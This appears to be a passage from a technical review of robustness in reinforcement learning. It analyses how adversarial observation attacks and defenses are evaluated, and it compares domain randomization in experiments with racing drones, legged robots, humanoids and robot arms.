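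On the landing game, the PPO agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, apparently doing better than when undisturbed. With one defense, it scored −16.6. Mohan and colleagues warn that this agent was close to a random baseline and that its scores above 1 are not evidence of robustness. When undisturbed return is near zero, dividing by it turns small changes into large scores.

In the highway task, the PPO agent scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations that Mohan and colleagues list, even when a defense replaced some of its observations. It had probably learned to ignore its observations. Corrupting observations doesn't hurt an agent that ignores them, but a better agent might earn much more reward by using them.

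Without a defense, the highway agent trained with soft actor-critic scored about 1.00 under every attack. Averaging its last three observations lowered the score to about 0.54, and a detector that replaced suspicious observations lowered it to about 0.16. The attacks alone did no harm, so the defenses must have caused most of the 46% and 84% losses. The protection gain is negative, and these defenses would not be worth using however often attacks occurred.

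### Test ranges and attack sizes

A designer might reasonably expect each mass on a robot to be within a factor of two of its reference value. On Ant, that covers only about 2% of the suite's range for the front left leg, 3% for the other front leg and 17% for the torso, so all three masses are within a factor of two in about one ten-thousandth of the test volume. On HalfCheetah, the same calculation for friction and two masses gives about 7%. The suite's average-case returns therefore come mostly from robots outside the range the designer would expect.

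With corrupted observations, the range is the attack size ε, which researchers usually copy from earlier work. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) follows five earlier studies in using 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker. Reusing these values makes scores easier to compare but doesn't relate the scores to the errors of any real sensor.

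The choice of ε can decide whether a defense seems worthwhile. Advis has a nominal return 955 points lower than SA-Reg's on Hopper. Andam and colleagues tested both agents with one family of attacks at three sizes:

| Attack size ε | SA-Reg | Advis | Gain from Advis | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,366 | 2,006 | 640 | 60% |
| 0.075 | 1,363 | 1,613 | 250 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 1,079 | 1,116 | 37 | 96% |

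Testing only at an attack strength of 0.10 would show almost no benefit over SA-Reg, while testing at 0.05 would show a large gain, though attacks would still have to occur in most episodes to justify the nominal loss. Schott and colleagues avoid relying on a single strength by plotting each agent's return over a range of them.

### Attackers that are too weak

A learned attacker needs training, and a poorly tuned one may miss weaknesses. If the defended agent is tested against a weak attacker and the ordinary agent against a strong one, the measured G is too large.

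Andam and colleagues used three families of learned attackers. Robust SARSA trains a network to estimate the victim's return from each action and picks false observations that lower it. SA-RL trains an attack policy that outputs the false observation directly. PA-AD first learns which action would hurt the victim most, then looks for a false observation that causes it. For each agent they trained 432 attackers with Robust SARSA, 600 with SA-RL and 1,296 with PA-AD. Their search grids contain 776 distinct settings, so the total of 2,328 evidently comes from training each setting with three seeds. They say earlier work usually used 30 to 200.

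To test whether good attacker settings transfer between agents, researchers in one study trained 432 PA-AD attackers against each of six defenses and kept the strongest 5% for each, or about 22 settings. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings two sets share divided by the number of distinct settings in the two combined. If two sets of 22 share four settings, the similarity is 4/40, or 10%. The similarities were low, so an attacker tuned against an old defense may be poorly tuned against a new one.

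The strongest attack family also varied between agents. Robust SARSA did the most damage in ten of the 18 combinations of method and body, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. On Walker, PA-ATLA had a return of 4,701 under the best SA-RL attack but only 1,624 under the best Robust SARSA attack. Advis had 2,155 under SA-RL and 3,190 under Robust SARSA. Testing with SA-RL alone would show PA-ATLA with more than twice the return of Advis, but Advis has the higher return when each agent faces its most damaging attack from the three families.

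The ranking also depends on how experimenters summarize results across attacks. In one test of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median return over 432 attackers failed catastrophically against some of them. Another agent had no such failures but had a lower mean and median. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the minimum return over attackers or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return against the strongest attackers. On Walker, Advis has a higher CVaR than SA-Reg when the average covers the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, and a lower CVaR when it covers more.

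Later tests cast doubt on some early scores. RADIAL's original Hopper agent had a return of 3,252 under a single type of attack, while the one Andam and colleagues trained had a return of 859 under their strongest attack. On Walker, the figures were 4,475 and 543. Some of the difference may come from differences in the retrained agents, since the retrained Walker agent's nominal return was also much lower. On HalfCheetah, the return under attack hardly changed.

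Testing all six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per body, more than most researchers can run. A smaller search may be enough. Andam and colleagues drew 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings for Robust SARSA attacks on PA-ATLA, and the strongest attacks in the larger samples were nearly as strong as the strongest in the full grid.

An attack that uses more computation can be weaker. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on a small grid, each seeing only the cells around it. Robots without a defense succeeded 95.8% of the time when they weren't attacked. A one-step gradient attack reduced this to 2.5%, while a ten-step attack of the same size, restarted from five random points, reduced it only to 72.5%. The best defense raised success under the one-step attack by at least 75 percentage points, averaged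 over three fine-tuning runs, but by only 10 points under the ten-step attack.

### Changes outside the training set

Even a well-tuned attack tests only the kind of disturbance it can produce. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied simple image changes to Atari games that require no knowledge of the agent, such as shifting, rotating or blurring the picture, or altering its brightness. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary agent's score to 2 points, while an attack designed for that agent left it with 15.

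Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN, which adds a state-adversarial penalty to a Q-learning agent, and by RADIAL. The measure of damage was

impact = (clean score − changed score) / (clean score − lowest possible score).

Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents were less robust than ordinary ones over a wide range of natural changes. In one test, increasing brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent's.

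The evidence for this conclusion comes from tests that vary the strength of each change, but results at fixed strengths are mixed. In twelve comparisons with the ordinary agent on BankHeist and Pong, SA-DDQN lost less performance in five and more in four, while RADIAL lost less in three and more in seven. Most of the impacts were above 0.95, meaning that nearly every agent had collapsed and their results differed little. The largest difference favored adversarial training. Blurring BankHeist had an impact of 0.003 on SA-DDQN and 0.983 on the ordinary agent.

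Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training mainly protects against fine-grained changes, because attacks add high-frequency detail to an image. A brightness change affects broad areas and may also exceed the bound used in training. If Korkmaz measured brightness in the usual 256 pixel levels, even an increase of 3.1 is about three times the common training bound of one level. The result is compatible with the defense working as designed inside its bound and failing badly outside it.

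The impact measure also makes C impossible to calculate, because it compares each agent only with its own clean score. If the lowest possible score is zero, an agent that falls from 1,000 to 250 has an impact of 0.75, and one that falls from 500 to 250 has an impact of 0.5. The second agent looks more robust, but both score 250 after the change, and the second scores half as much as the first before it.

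Other experiments suggest that the finding depends on the kind of change. Ahmed found that robots trained against gradient attacks also did better than ordinary ones under random sensor noise. Andam and colleagues cite Korkmaz's work, but their main comparison uses only learned attackers, so it can't show whether Advis would still perform well after a change in brightness.

### Selecting agents before the test

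Experimenters usually train many versions of an agent and report one. In their work on learned penalty weights, Andam and colleagues first selected agents by nominal performance. They then discarded those that did poorly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers, tested the rest against the full set of attackers, and reported the agent that did best under attack. They evaluated Advis in a similar way.

Selecting by nominal score first removes agents that lost a lot of nominal return, including any that were unusually well protected in exchange. The reported losses may therefore be smaller than those a designer concerned mainly with attacks would accept. The final step favors agents that were lucky in training. If ten runs of a method have the same expected return under attack and a standard deviation of 500, the best will on average be about 770 above the mean. Someone who repeats the method once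 should expect a return near the mean.

Ahmed selected among saved versions of the defended policy by their average success under four attack settings, because selecting by clean success had usually picked an early, fragile version. The new method picked a later version with slightly lower clean reward and much better worst-case performance, though Ahmed gives no figures for the difference. If the ordinary policy was not selected in the same way, part of the measured G comes from the selection rather than the training method.

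### Few training runs and unusual averages

Training the same method twice with different random seeds can produce very different policies. Zouitine and colleagues used ten seeds and still warn that high variance often prevents statistical conclusions. The number of seeds needed per method is roughly

n = 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods and d is the difference to detect. With this many seeds, a test at the usual 5% level detects a real difference of size d about 80% of the time. For the worst-case difference between M2TD3 and randomization, the suite's figures give about 23 seeds on Walker, 240 on HumanoidStandup and 430 on Hopper.

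More test episodes can't replace more training runs. Mohan and colleagues ran 600 episodes for each of their 192 combinations, using three random seeds. The seeds varied only the test episodes, not the training, so the results describe six particular networks. Ahmed's three runs of the best defense all started from the same trained policy, so their spread probably understates the variation between complete training runs.

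Small samples make a small C especially hard to measure. Ahmed reports clean success rates of 95.8% for the ordinary robots and 96.7% for the simpler of two defenses. These rates match 115 and 116 successes out of 120, a difference of one robot reaching its goal. If the outcomes were independent, each rate would have a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

The measured cost also depends on which average is reported. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of episodes ranked by return, and cite 2021 work by Agarwal and colleagues on statistics in deep reinforcement learning. This mean is less sensitive to a few extreme results, but the break-even formula requires the ordinary mean. If 80% of episodes return 400 and 20% return 5,600, the interquartile mean is 400, the ordinary mean is 1,440 and the standard deviation is 2,080. Andam and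 colleagues report similar figures for SA-Reg on Walker under its strongest attack, with an interquartile mean of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097, so the ordinary mean there may well have been several times higher than 401.

### The numbers a study must publish

A reader can calculate C, G and the break-even frequency from four mean returns:

| Finished policy | Nominal condition | One stated bad condition |
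|---|---|---|
| Comparison policy | mean and standard error | mean and standard error |
| Robust policy | mean and standard error | mean and standard error |

All four means must be in raw units and come from the same two training methods, with the same rule for selecting agents. The standard errors must reflect differences between independent training runs, so the number of runs should be published too. The four means, their standard errors and the number of runs make nine numbers. Each additional bad condition adds one column.

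A study should describe the bad condition precisely enough to compare it with operating records, for example as a torso 20% heavier than modeled. If the condition involves a learned attacker, the study should also state how many settings the experimenters tried against each policy.

Ahmed comes closest to meeting this standard. The ordinary robots succeeded 95.8% of the time without attacks and 2.5% in the worst setting. With the best defense, the rates were 95.0% and 77.5%. The loss without attacks (C) is 0.8 percentage points and the gain in the worst setting (G) is 75, so the break-even frequency is about 1%. If sampling error hid a true C of 6 points, the break-even frequency would be about 7%, and independent training runs might widen the range.

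Each of the other studies lacks at least one of the four means. Zouitine and colleagues omit the nominal column, and Andam and colleagues omit the comparison row. Korkmaz, like Mohan and colleagues, compares defenses mainly through ratios.

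## Flight experiments with racing drones

Racing drones are convenient for measuring how much speed a robust controller gives up, because they are built to fly fast. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained racing policies that differ only in the amount of domain randomization, then flew them on real drones. This is the clearest flight test of the trade-off, because most hardware projects change several settings at once.

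### Two drones and four amounts of randomization

The drones are quadcopters, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. The small one has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the large one, and its motors spin about 50% faster. The track is a figure eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide, in a space of 10 by 10 metres.

Ferede and colleagues first flew each drone by hand and fitted a model to the recordings, with parameters such as thrust, drag and motor delay. For each drone they then trained policies in simulation with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% randomization. At 30%, the simulator multiplies each parameter by a separate random number between 0.7 and 1.3. The policy is a small neural network that commands the four motors directly. It earns reward for getting closer to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. It loses 10 points for a collision,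 and missing a gate ends the episode.

Each policy flew 1,000 simulated episodes of up to 12 seconds and then three real flights of 12 seconds. The table gives averages, except for the number of gates, where it gives the range over the three flights.

| Drone and randomization | Simulated reward | Simulated crashes | Flown reward | Flown speed (m/s) | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
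| Small, 0% | 78.6 | 0.6% | 8.1 | 6.5 | 5–7 |
| Small, 10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 59.7 | 7.1 | 38–39 |
| Small, 20% | 69.0 | 0% | 55.6 | 6.5 | 35–36 |
| Small, 30% | 60.0 | 0% | 53.6 | 6.4 | 37 |
| Large, 0% | 99.4 | 2.0% | 13.0 | 7.3 | 8–13 |
| Large, 10% | 92.8 | 1.5% | 72.2 | 8.7 | 46–47 |
| Large, 20% | 88.3 | 0.3% | 71.3 | 8.1 | 48–49 |
| Large, 30% | 74.0 | 0.1% | 62.9 | 7.0 | 41–42 |

In simulation, 30% randomization cut the mean reward by about a quarter on both drones. On the large drone it also cut crashes from 2.0% to 0.1%. The mean reward already includes those crashes, so someone who had only the simulator would choose the policy without randomization, which failed every time in real flight.

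### Why the simulated loss is not the real loss

The policy without randomization scores its 79 or 99 points only on a drone that matches the fitted model. If we treat the fitted model as the nominal condition and the real drone as the bad one, the 30% policy on the large drone has a C of 25 and a G of 50, which gives a break-even frequency of about a third. But every race takes place on the real drone, so p is 100% and the loss occurs only in simulation.

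A designer who chooses 30% randomization gives up speed relative to the best policy that can actually fly the course. In this experiment, that is the policy with 10% randomization, the lowest level that still flew. The 30% policy's mean speed was about 10% lower than the 10% policy's on the small drone and 19% lower on the large one. Its reward was 10% and 13% lower, respectively.

Ferede and colleagues also replayed each flight in the simulator from the same starting state. In these replays, the 30% policy's reward was 22% below the 10% policy's on both drones, nearly twice the gap measured in flight. The gap was smaller in flight because the 10% policy's reward dropped 23% to 24% from its simulated value, while the 30% policy's dropped only 12% to 15%.

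The loss measured in flight at 30% randomization is relative to the 10% policy, which may not be the fastest policy that would have flown successfully. Nobody flew a policy with 5% randomization. It might have failed, or it might have been faster than the 10% policy, in which case the true loss at 30% is larger than measured.

These flights also show no benefit from the extra randomization. Every policy trained with 10% randomization or more completed all its flights. Only the battery charge changed, from full in the first flight to nearly empty in the third. Rewards fell by at most slightly over 1% between those flights, and they fell no less for the more heavily randomized policies.

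Three flights are very few, though, since a policy that fails 60% of the time would still complete three in a row about 6% of the time. All three also used the same trained network, so they don't show how results vary between training runs. Flying the 10% and 30% policies with an added payload or a chipped propeller would test the protection better.

### Faster flight, fewer gates

On the large drone, the 20% policy passed more gates than the 10% policy, although it flew more slowly and earned slightly less reward. Dividing distance flown by gates passed gives about 2.2 metres per gate for the 10% policy and 2.0 for the 20% policy, so the faster policy evidently took wider turns. On the small drone, the 30% policy also passed more gates than the faster 20% policy.

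In a race, the number of gates passed in a given time matters more than mean speed. The 30% policy passed 4% fewer gates than the 10% policy on the small drone and 10% fewer on the large one. These losses are at most half the corresponding losses in mean speed.

Some of the lost speed is due to the reward used in training. Ferede and colleagues calculated the fastest possible lap for the large drone, ignoring drag, and got 1.07 seconds. Their fastest trained policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in flight. When they forced the calculated route through the centre of every gate, its lap time rose to 1.53 seconds, close to what the policies achieved in simulation. The reward measures progress towards gate centres, so it does little to encourage cutting corners. Improving the reward might well reduce lap times more than improving the choice of randomization.

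### One policy for both drones

Ferede and colleagues also trained a general policy on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones, with no input identifying which drone it was flying. The policy completed all six real flights. Its mean speed was about 10% lower than that of the 10% policies on both drones, and its reward was 17% lower on the small drone and 15% lower on the large one. In simulation, the specialized policies crashed in at least 99.8% of episodes on the other drone.

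That is a large gain in protection, but an operator who owns both drones can load the right network on each. The general policy is more useful for a drone that nobody has modeled yet, as long as the drone's parameters fall within the training ranges.

The general policy also did better than the 30% policy in some respects, despite its wider ranges. On the large drone it averaged 7.8 m/s and passed 46 gates per flight, while the 30% policy averaged 7.0 m/s and passed 41 or 42. A likely explanation is that at 30% the simulator varies the turning effect of each of the four motors independently, so the policy has to handle badly lopsided drones. For the general policy, the simulator draws one value for the whole drone and lets each motor differ from it only a little. Real motors of the same type probably differ in the second way, so the 30% ranges would be another example of an uncertainty set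 that leaves out links between errors.

To help the general policy identify which drone it was flying, Ferede and colleagues added the last one to three actions or states to the network's inputs. In other runs they supplied the drone's true parameters. None of these changes clearly raised the reward in simulation, so the team did not fly the modified networks.

The failure with true parameters is puzzling, because a network given a drone's true parameters could in principle fly like the specialist for that drone. In simulation, the specialists earned 21% more reward than the general policy on the small drone and 29% more on the large one, so training must have failed to find a better policy. Ferede and colleagues suggest longer training, other settings or a different way of presenting the parameters.

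Later work from the same laboratory at Delft University of Technology had more success with a network with memory. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a world model, which learns to predict how the drone and its surroundings will change, and had it estimate the drone's parameters during flight. As the battery drains, the policy uses the falling estimate of maximum motor speed to adjust the drone's path. The drone reached 21 m/s using only onboard computing.

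### Choosing which parameters to randomize

*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes a second flight experiment, which varied the amount of randomization for a 44-gram quadcopter that only had to hover. The standard ranges were ±10% for mass, ±20% for inertia, motors and thrust, and ±1 cm for the centre of gravity. The researchers multiplied all these ranges by a common factor and measured the drone's mean distance from its target position.

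| Controller | Mean distance from target (mm) |
|---|---|
| No randomization | 285 |
| Half the standard ranges | 100 |
| Standard ranges | 43 |
| 1.5 times the standard ranges | 71 |
| Conventional PID controller | 28 |

Without randomization, the drone flew stably but at the wrong height, probably because of small errors in the modeled mass and thrust. Beyond the standard ranges, accuracy got worse again, which Gräfe and colleagues attribute to the demand for robustness. They recommend ranges of 10% to 20%. The conventional controller on the drone's firmware was more accurate than any of the learned ones. It corrects its commands according to the accumulated error, so a constant mistake in the weight hardly affects it. To correct such mistakes without randomization, Gräfe and colleagues suggest adding a constant offset to the motor commands.

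Randomizing every parameter by the same percentage is also rather crude. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) compared measurement and randomization one parameter at a time. Randomizing the thrust coefficient made flight much more robust. Randomizing mass and inertia, which engineers can measure accurately, was counterproductive, and randomizing the motors' response time had no significant benefit. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training and deployment system for quadcopters, does not randomize the drone's own physical parameters and relies on careful measurement instead.

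Some randomization may involve no conflict between conditions. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Drone Racing*, randomized lighting, backgrounds and the look of the gates while training a network to find the flight direction from camera images. In real flights under unfamiliar conditions, performance improved by up to 36%. The right direction to the next gate is the same in bright and dim light, so a sufficiently capable network can be correct in both. But a policy that cannot tell a heavy drone from a light one has to compromise, because the two need different thrust.

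### Ranges in a race against human champions

In April 2025, the Delft laboratory won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The drone had to complete two laps through 11 gates using one camera and its inertial sensors. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe training several policies with different ranges and rewards to vary the balance between speed and robustness. They named each policy after its best time in seconds.

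The fastest controller, M16, finished in 16.56 seconds. It started as a copy of M17, which had ranges of mostly 40%, and continued training with the thrust range narrowed to 15% and many other ranges widened slightly. The most reliable controller, M23, had ranges of mostly 50% and completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%). M17 completed five of seven, but the difference could easily be chance. The drone's top speed on the competition track was 28.2 m/s.

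The competition policies can't be used to measure the loss from randomization alone, or to conclude that wider ranges made M23 slower. M19, M22 and M23 all had ranges of mostly 50%, but their best times ran from about 19 to 23 seconds. During training, M22 and M23 earned no extra reward for progress faster than 10 m/s, which probably explains much of the difference.

Bahnam and colleagues ran each policy 100 times in simulation with 30% randomization, and the average completion times closely matched those of the real flights. Simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the position estimated from camera images. Both of M17's crashes happened after vibration and hard turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit. Once the software replaced such readings with accelerations predicted by a model, M17 completed its remaining three flights.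 Randomizing mass or thrust over wider ranges would probably not have prevented those crashes.

Bahnam and colleagues also recorded the forces, turning moments and motor speeds on their fastest lap. These differed substantially from the nominal model but mostly stayed within 30% of it. Such measurements are a much better basis for choosing ranges than a round number. They also give reason for caution about the 10% that sufficed in the smaller Delft arena, where speeds stayed below about 13 m/s and the air had less effect on the drone.

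Competition rules also influence the choice. In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest run counted. If a policy completes five runs in seven and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one finish in three attempts is 98%, so a fast but fragile policy makes sense. Such a policy is riskier in a knockout heat, where a single crash can end the race.

### Preparing for other drones

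*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used much narrower physical ranges, randomizing thrust, torque, drag and inertia by ±10% and mass by ±5%, and added a control delay of up to 40 milliseconds. Geles and colleagues had an accurate model but wanted to cover complex airflow and differences between drones, and to stop policies from memorizing a sequence of commands. Their drones weighed 220 ± 3 grams, so even the ±5% range for mass was more than three times as wide as the actual variation. They compared methods of training against opponents and kept the ranges fixed, so the speed lost to physical randomization is unknown.

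The loss from preparing for opponents is easier to see. Geles and colleagues compared policies trained alone with policies trained by league play, in which the learner races against earlier versions of itself and a fixed set of 20 other policies. In 64,000 simulated races with four drones, the policies trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds per lap and the league-play policies 4.96, a loss of 0.6%. In separate races with one to eight copies of the same policy, league play reduced the average crash rate from 78% to 23%. This test exaggerates the danger for policies trained alone, because identical copies choose the same line and tend to collide at the first gate.

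A policy trained only against earlier versions of itself averaged 5.06 seconds per lap and completed about 80% of the race. The policy trained with league play was faster and safer, so most of the self-play policy's 0.13-second loss was unnecessary.

In real-world time trials, the league-play policy completed all 13 runs. Its best three-lap time was 16.07 seconds, compared with 17.11 for a five-time Swiss champion, and its speed reached 22 m/s. When four autonomous drones raced together, each completed 91% of the race on average.

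In the simulated races, the policies trained alone finished first most often, though they also crashed most often. Geles and colleagues accept that these policies may be the better choice when only winning counts, but they prefer league play whenever the scoring rewards consistent finishes.

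## Trials on walking robots and robot arms

A walking robot can avoid many falls by taking short steps, so the performance it loses through robust training is often speed. A robot arm can also lose time by approaching every object gently in case it is heavy or slippery.

### How wide ranges slow a robot

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how domain randomization can make a policy cautious even on the nominal robot. A policy trained on widely different dynamics may favor actions that are safe across the whole range. Suppose a quadruped's torso may weigh anything from 2 to 6.5 kg. A push strong enough to lift the heaviest torso quickly will throw the lightest one into the air. If the policy cannot tell how heavy the torso is, gentle pushes are safer because they leave time to correct the height.

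Slippery floors have a similar effect on speed. Suppose a robot walking at v metres per second slips and falls if the floor's friction coefficient is below 0.4v. Its reward is v if it stays upright and −5 if it falls. The policy can't sense the friction, which the simulator draws uniformly from a range around 0.6.

| Friction range in training | Best single speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 1.5 |
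| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 1.2 | 0 |

In every row, the best policy walks only as fast as the most slippery floor allows, because going faster would lose more reward through falls than it would gain through speed. With the widest range, the best policy stands still. This policy maximizes average return, so a robot can freeze even without a max-min objective. If the penalty for a fall were 1 point instead of 5, the best policy for the widest range would walk at 1 m/s and fall on a third of the floors. A robot that could measure the friction beforehand would average 1.5 m/s on the same floors and never fall. Vehicles that plan for every possible movement of people nearby can stop for a similar reason.

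The reward function can make standing still more attractive than it looks. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, reward a humanoid for matching a commanded forward speed with the term

exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² / 0.15).

A motionless robot gets about 1% of this reward when the commanded speed is 0.8 m/s, but 77% when it is 0.2 m/s. It can also collect the rewards for steady height and posture, which have larger weights. Separate rewards for stepping in the right rhythm discourage standing still.

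### Measuring slowness

Experimenters usually command a speed and record the tracking error, which is the difference between commanded and actual speed. They often report it as a root-mean-square error, the square root of the squared error averaged over time. A slow robot has a large error, but so does one that sways or overshoots, so top speed and task time are easier to interpret.

Stiff joints and high torques can also be signs of caution, because a policy can use them to brace the robot against disturbances without slowing it down. Bracing uses more energy and makes contact with the ground harsher.

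A robot may also ignore a command because its training failed. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, trained humanoids to walk like people in recorded motions. In simulation, one policy, which learned directly from the recordings in a single stage, took a few steps sideways and then settled into a near-standing posture. Another, which learned by copying a teacher with access to the full recorded motion, could sidestep. The first policy had failed to learn the movement, and narrower randomization might not have helped.

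### Legged robots with and without randomization

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) gives the most direct measurement of lost speed on hardware. Its trotting quadruped reached a maximum of 0.9 m/s with randomization and 1.1 m/s without, both in simulation and on the physical robot. Unlike the Delft drones, which couldn't fly the course without randomization, this robot could trot without it, so randomization lowered the top speed it could reach by 18%. Over 100 metres, the faster policy could lose 20 seconds to falls and still arrive at the same time.

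Some of the protection was also useless on this robot. In a second gait, pacing, policies trained with randomization and no velocity feedback generally did worse than unrandomized ones, except when the experimenters increased the delay between measurement and action. The physical robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it would almost never face long delays, and no benefit from protection against them could have made up for the loss.

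The value of randomization for a two-legged robot depended on the floor. *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021) found that the robot tended to walk robustly on hard floors, which closely match the simulator, whichever randomization scheme was used in training. Soft surfaces generally required a randomized policy, so an operator could estimate p from the share of soft ground on the robot's route. The paper also found that applying random actions at each step of training led to more conservative movements, so noise in training can slow a robot even when the physical parameters are correct.

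Removing randomization doesn't always make a robot faster. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compared policies trained for the same time with and without it. In an unrandomized simulator, the unrandomized policy averaged 2.6 m/s, slightly slower than the randomized policy, and survived about as often. On the physical robot, it made the bicycle vibrate strongly and fall immediately. These policies learn to maximize more than speed, so the result doesn't contradict the introduction's inequality.

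### Three ranges for a humanoid

Cha and colleagues compared three widths of randomization on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kg. They widened the main ranges together and reported the root-mean-square error in forward speed.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and link masses (multiple of default) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.0 |
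| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (ms) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Forward-speed error (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

These errors almost certainly come from simulation, although the appendix that lists them doesn't specify the setting. The middle value, 0.2013 m/s before rounding, matches the randomized policy's forward-speed error in a nominal MuJoCo test to four decimals. A separate hardware test would be very unlikely to produce the same number.

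The difference between simulators also helps explain the U shape. Cha and colleagues trained the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo, which calculates ground contact somewhat differently, so even the nominal test included a modeling error. The narrow ranges probably gave too little protection against that modeling error, while the wide ranges, according to Cha and colleagues, led to conservative behavior. The robot's error was 71% higher with the narrow ranges than with the middle setting, and 32% higher with the wide ones.

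Sideways and turning performance barely changed. Only one value was published for each range, so it is hard to know whether the 0.064 m/s difference between the middle and wide ranges would persist if the policies were retrained. Friction, mass, damping and delay all varied together, so the comparison also can't show which of them made the wide policy conservative.

The middle policy may have been slow. In another nominal test with a command of 0.8 m/s, randomized policies with these ranges averaged 0.42 m/s. That is an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s, and a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average shortfall, so the reported error of 0.201 can't describe the same runs. Cha and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 0.42 m/s is typical, the robot walked at about half the commanded speed even with the best of the three ranges.

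Their own method replaces most of the varied parameters with disturbances to the joint torques. At the start of each episode, the simulator gives a small neural network random weights. The network converts the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 N·m per joint, so the disturbance changes as the robot moves. In the main nominal test, the forward-speed error was 0.134 m/s, a third lower than with ordinary randomization. The new policy also succeeded in 99.7% of 2,048 simulated 20-second walks at a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary policy. These walks used parameters drawn from the ordinary policy's own training ranges.

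The ordinary policy had trained on those same ranges, so it had probably not reached its optimum. The new method also leaves half of the simulated robots undisturbed during training. This gives the nominal model far more weight than ordinary randomization does, much like moving along Xu and Mannor's curve towards nominal performance. Some of the improvement in tracking may come from this, and one could measure how much by disturbing every robot in training.

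On the real TOCABI, all methods tracked commands about equally well on an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. The researchers then added weight to the robot's feet and body and sent it across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Every tested policy trained with ordinary randomization fell, while those trained with the new torque disturbances completed the walk. The new method gave more protection with no clear loss on the laboratory floor. But the comparison was with another robust method, so this trial doesn't measure C against an unrandomized policy.

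### Faster and more natural movement

A set of randomized parameters that suits slow walking may omit some that matter at higher speeds. *Barkour* (Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an obstacle course for quadruped robots, modeled on dog agility contests. At speeds below 1 m/s, a standard set of randomized parameters worked well, but in jumps and climbs above 2 m/s the real robot behaved noticeably differently from the simulated one. The team added variation in the torso's inertia, the motors and the static friction of the joints, and found this critical for transfer to hardware.

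The robot failed at high speed because some parameters were missing from the randomization. Widening the mass or floor-friction ranges might have made it more cautious without preparing it for motors that respond differently. With the extra parameters, the robot reached 2.3 m/s at the 0.5-metre jump but cleared it in only 38% of trials. It completed the slalom poles and the steep ramp every time. Caluwaerts and colleagues don't report the robot's speed without the added randomization, so the speed lost to it is unknown.

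The researchers measured the loss from using one policy for several kinds of movement. Three specialist policies, with a program choosing between them, took 24.6 seconds on average to finish the course. A single network that had learned to imitate the specialists took 25.8 seconds, or 5% longer. Two small dogs took about 9 seconds. The researchers also trained a single policy by reinforcement learning on all the terrains at once. On the real robot, it could neither climb the ramp nor make the jump, even though half of its training data came from slopes. The imitating network could do both, so most of that loss must have come from training rather than from using a single policy.

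HuMBLE reports a kind of loss that speed and tracking error don't capture. When Zhang and colleagues first ran their final policy on a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, its ankles were too stiff. The simulated robot walked well, but the real one often stumbled when its foot met the floor at an unexpected angle. The stiffness came from too little variation in training, and training on rough terrain reduced the problem by exposing the policy to more ankle angles.

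However, rough terrain can interfere with learning a natural gait, so Zhang and colleagues started training the teacher policy on flat ground and added rough terrain only after the midpoint. They report no measurements of stumbling or style with and without this change, so neither C nor G is known. They also trained a G1 policy that ignores the robot's own estimate of its speed, because that estimate can drift outdoors. This policy kept the robot stable when the estimate was poor but followed speed commands less precisely.

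### Robot arms

*Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues, 2022) compared four randomization strategies, with three randomized parameters, on a reaching and balancing task for a robot arm. More randomization helped transfer to the real arm, but it could also stop the algorithm from finding a good policy in simulation. Full randomization and fine-tuning transferred better than the other strategies. As with the drones, a designer who relied only on simulated scores could have misjudged the strategies.

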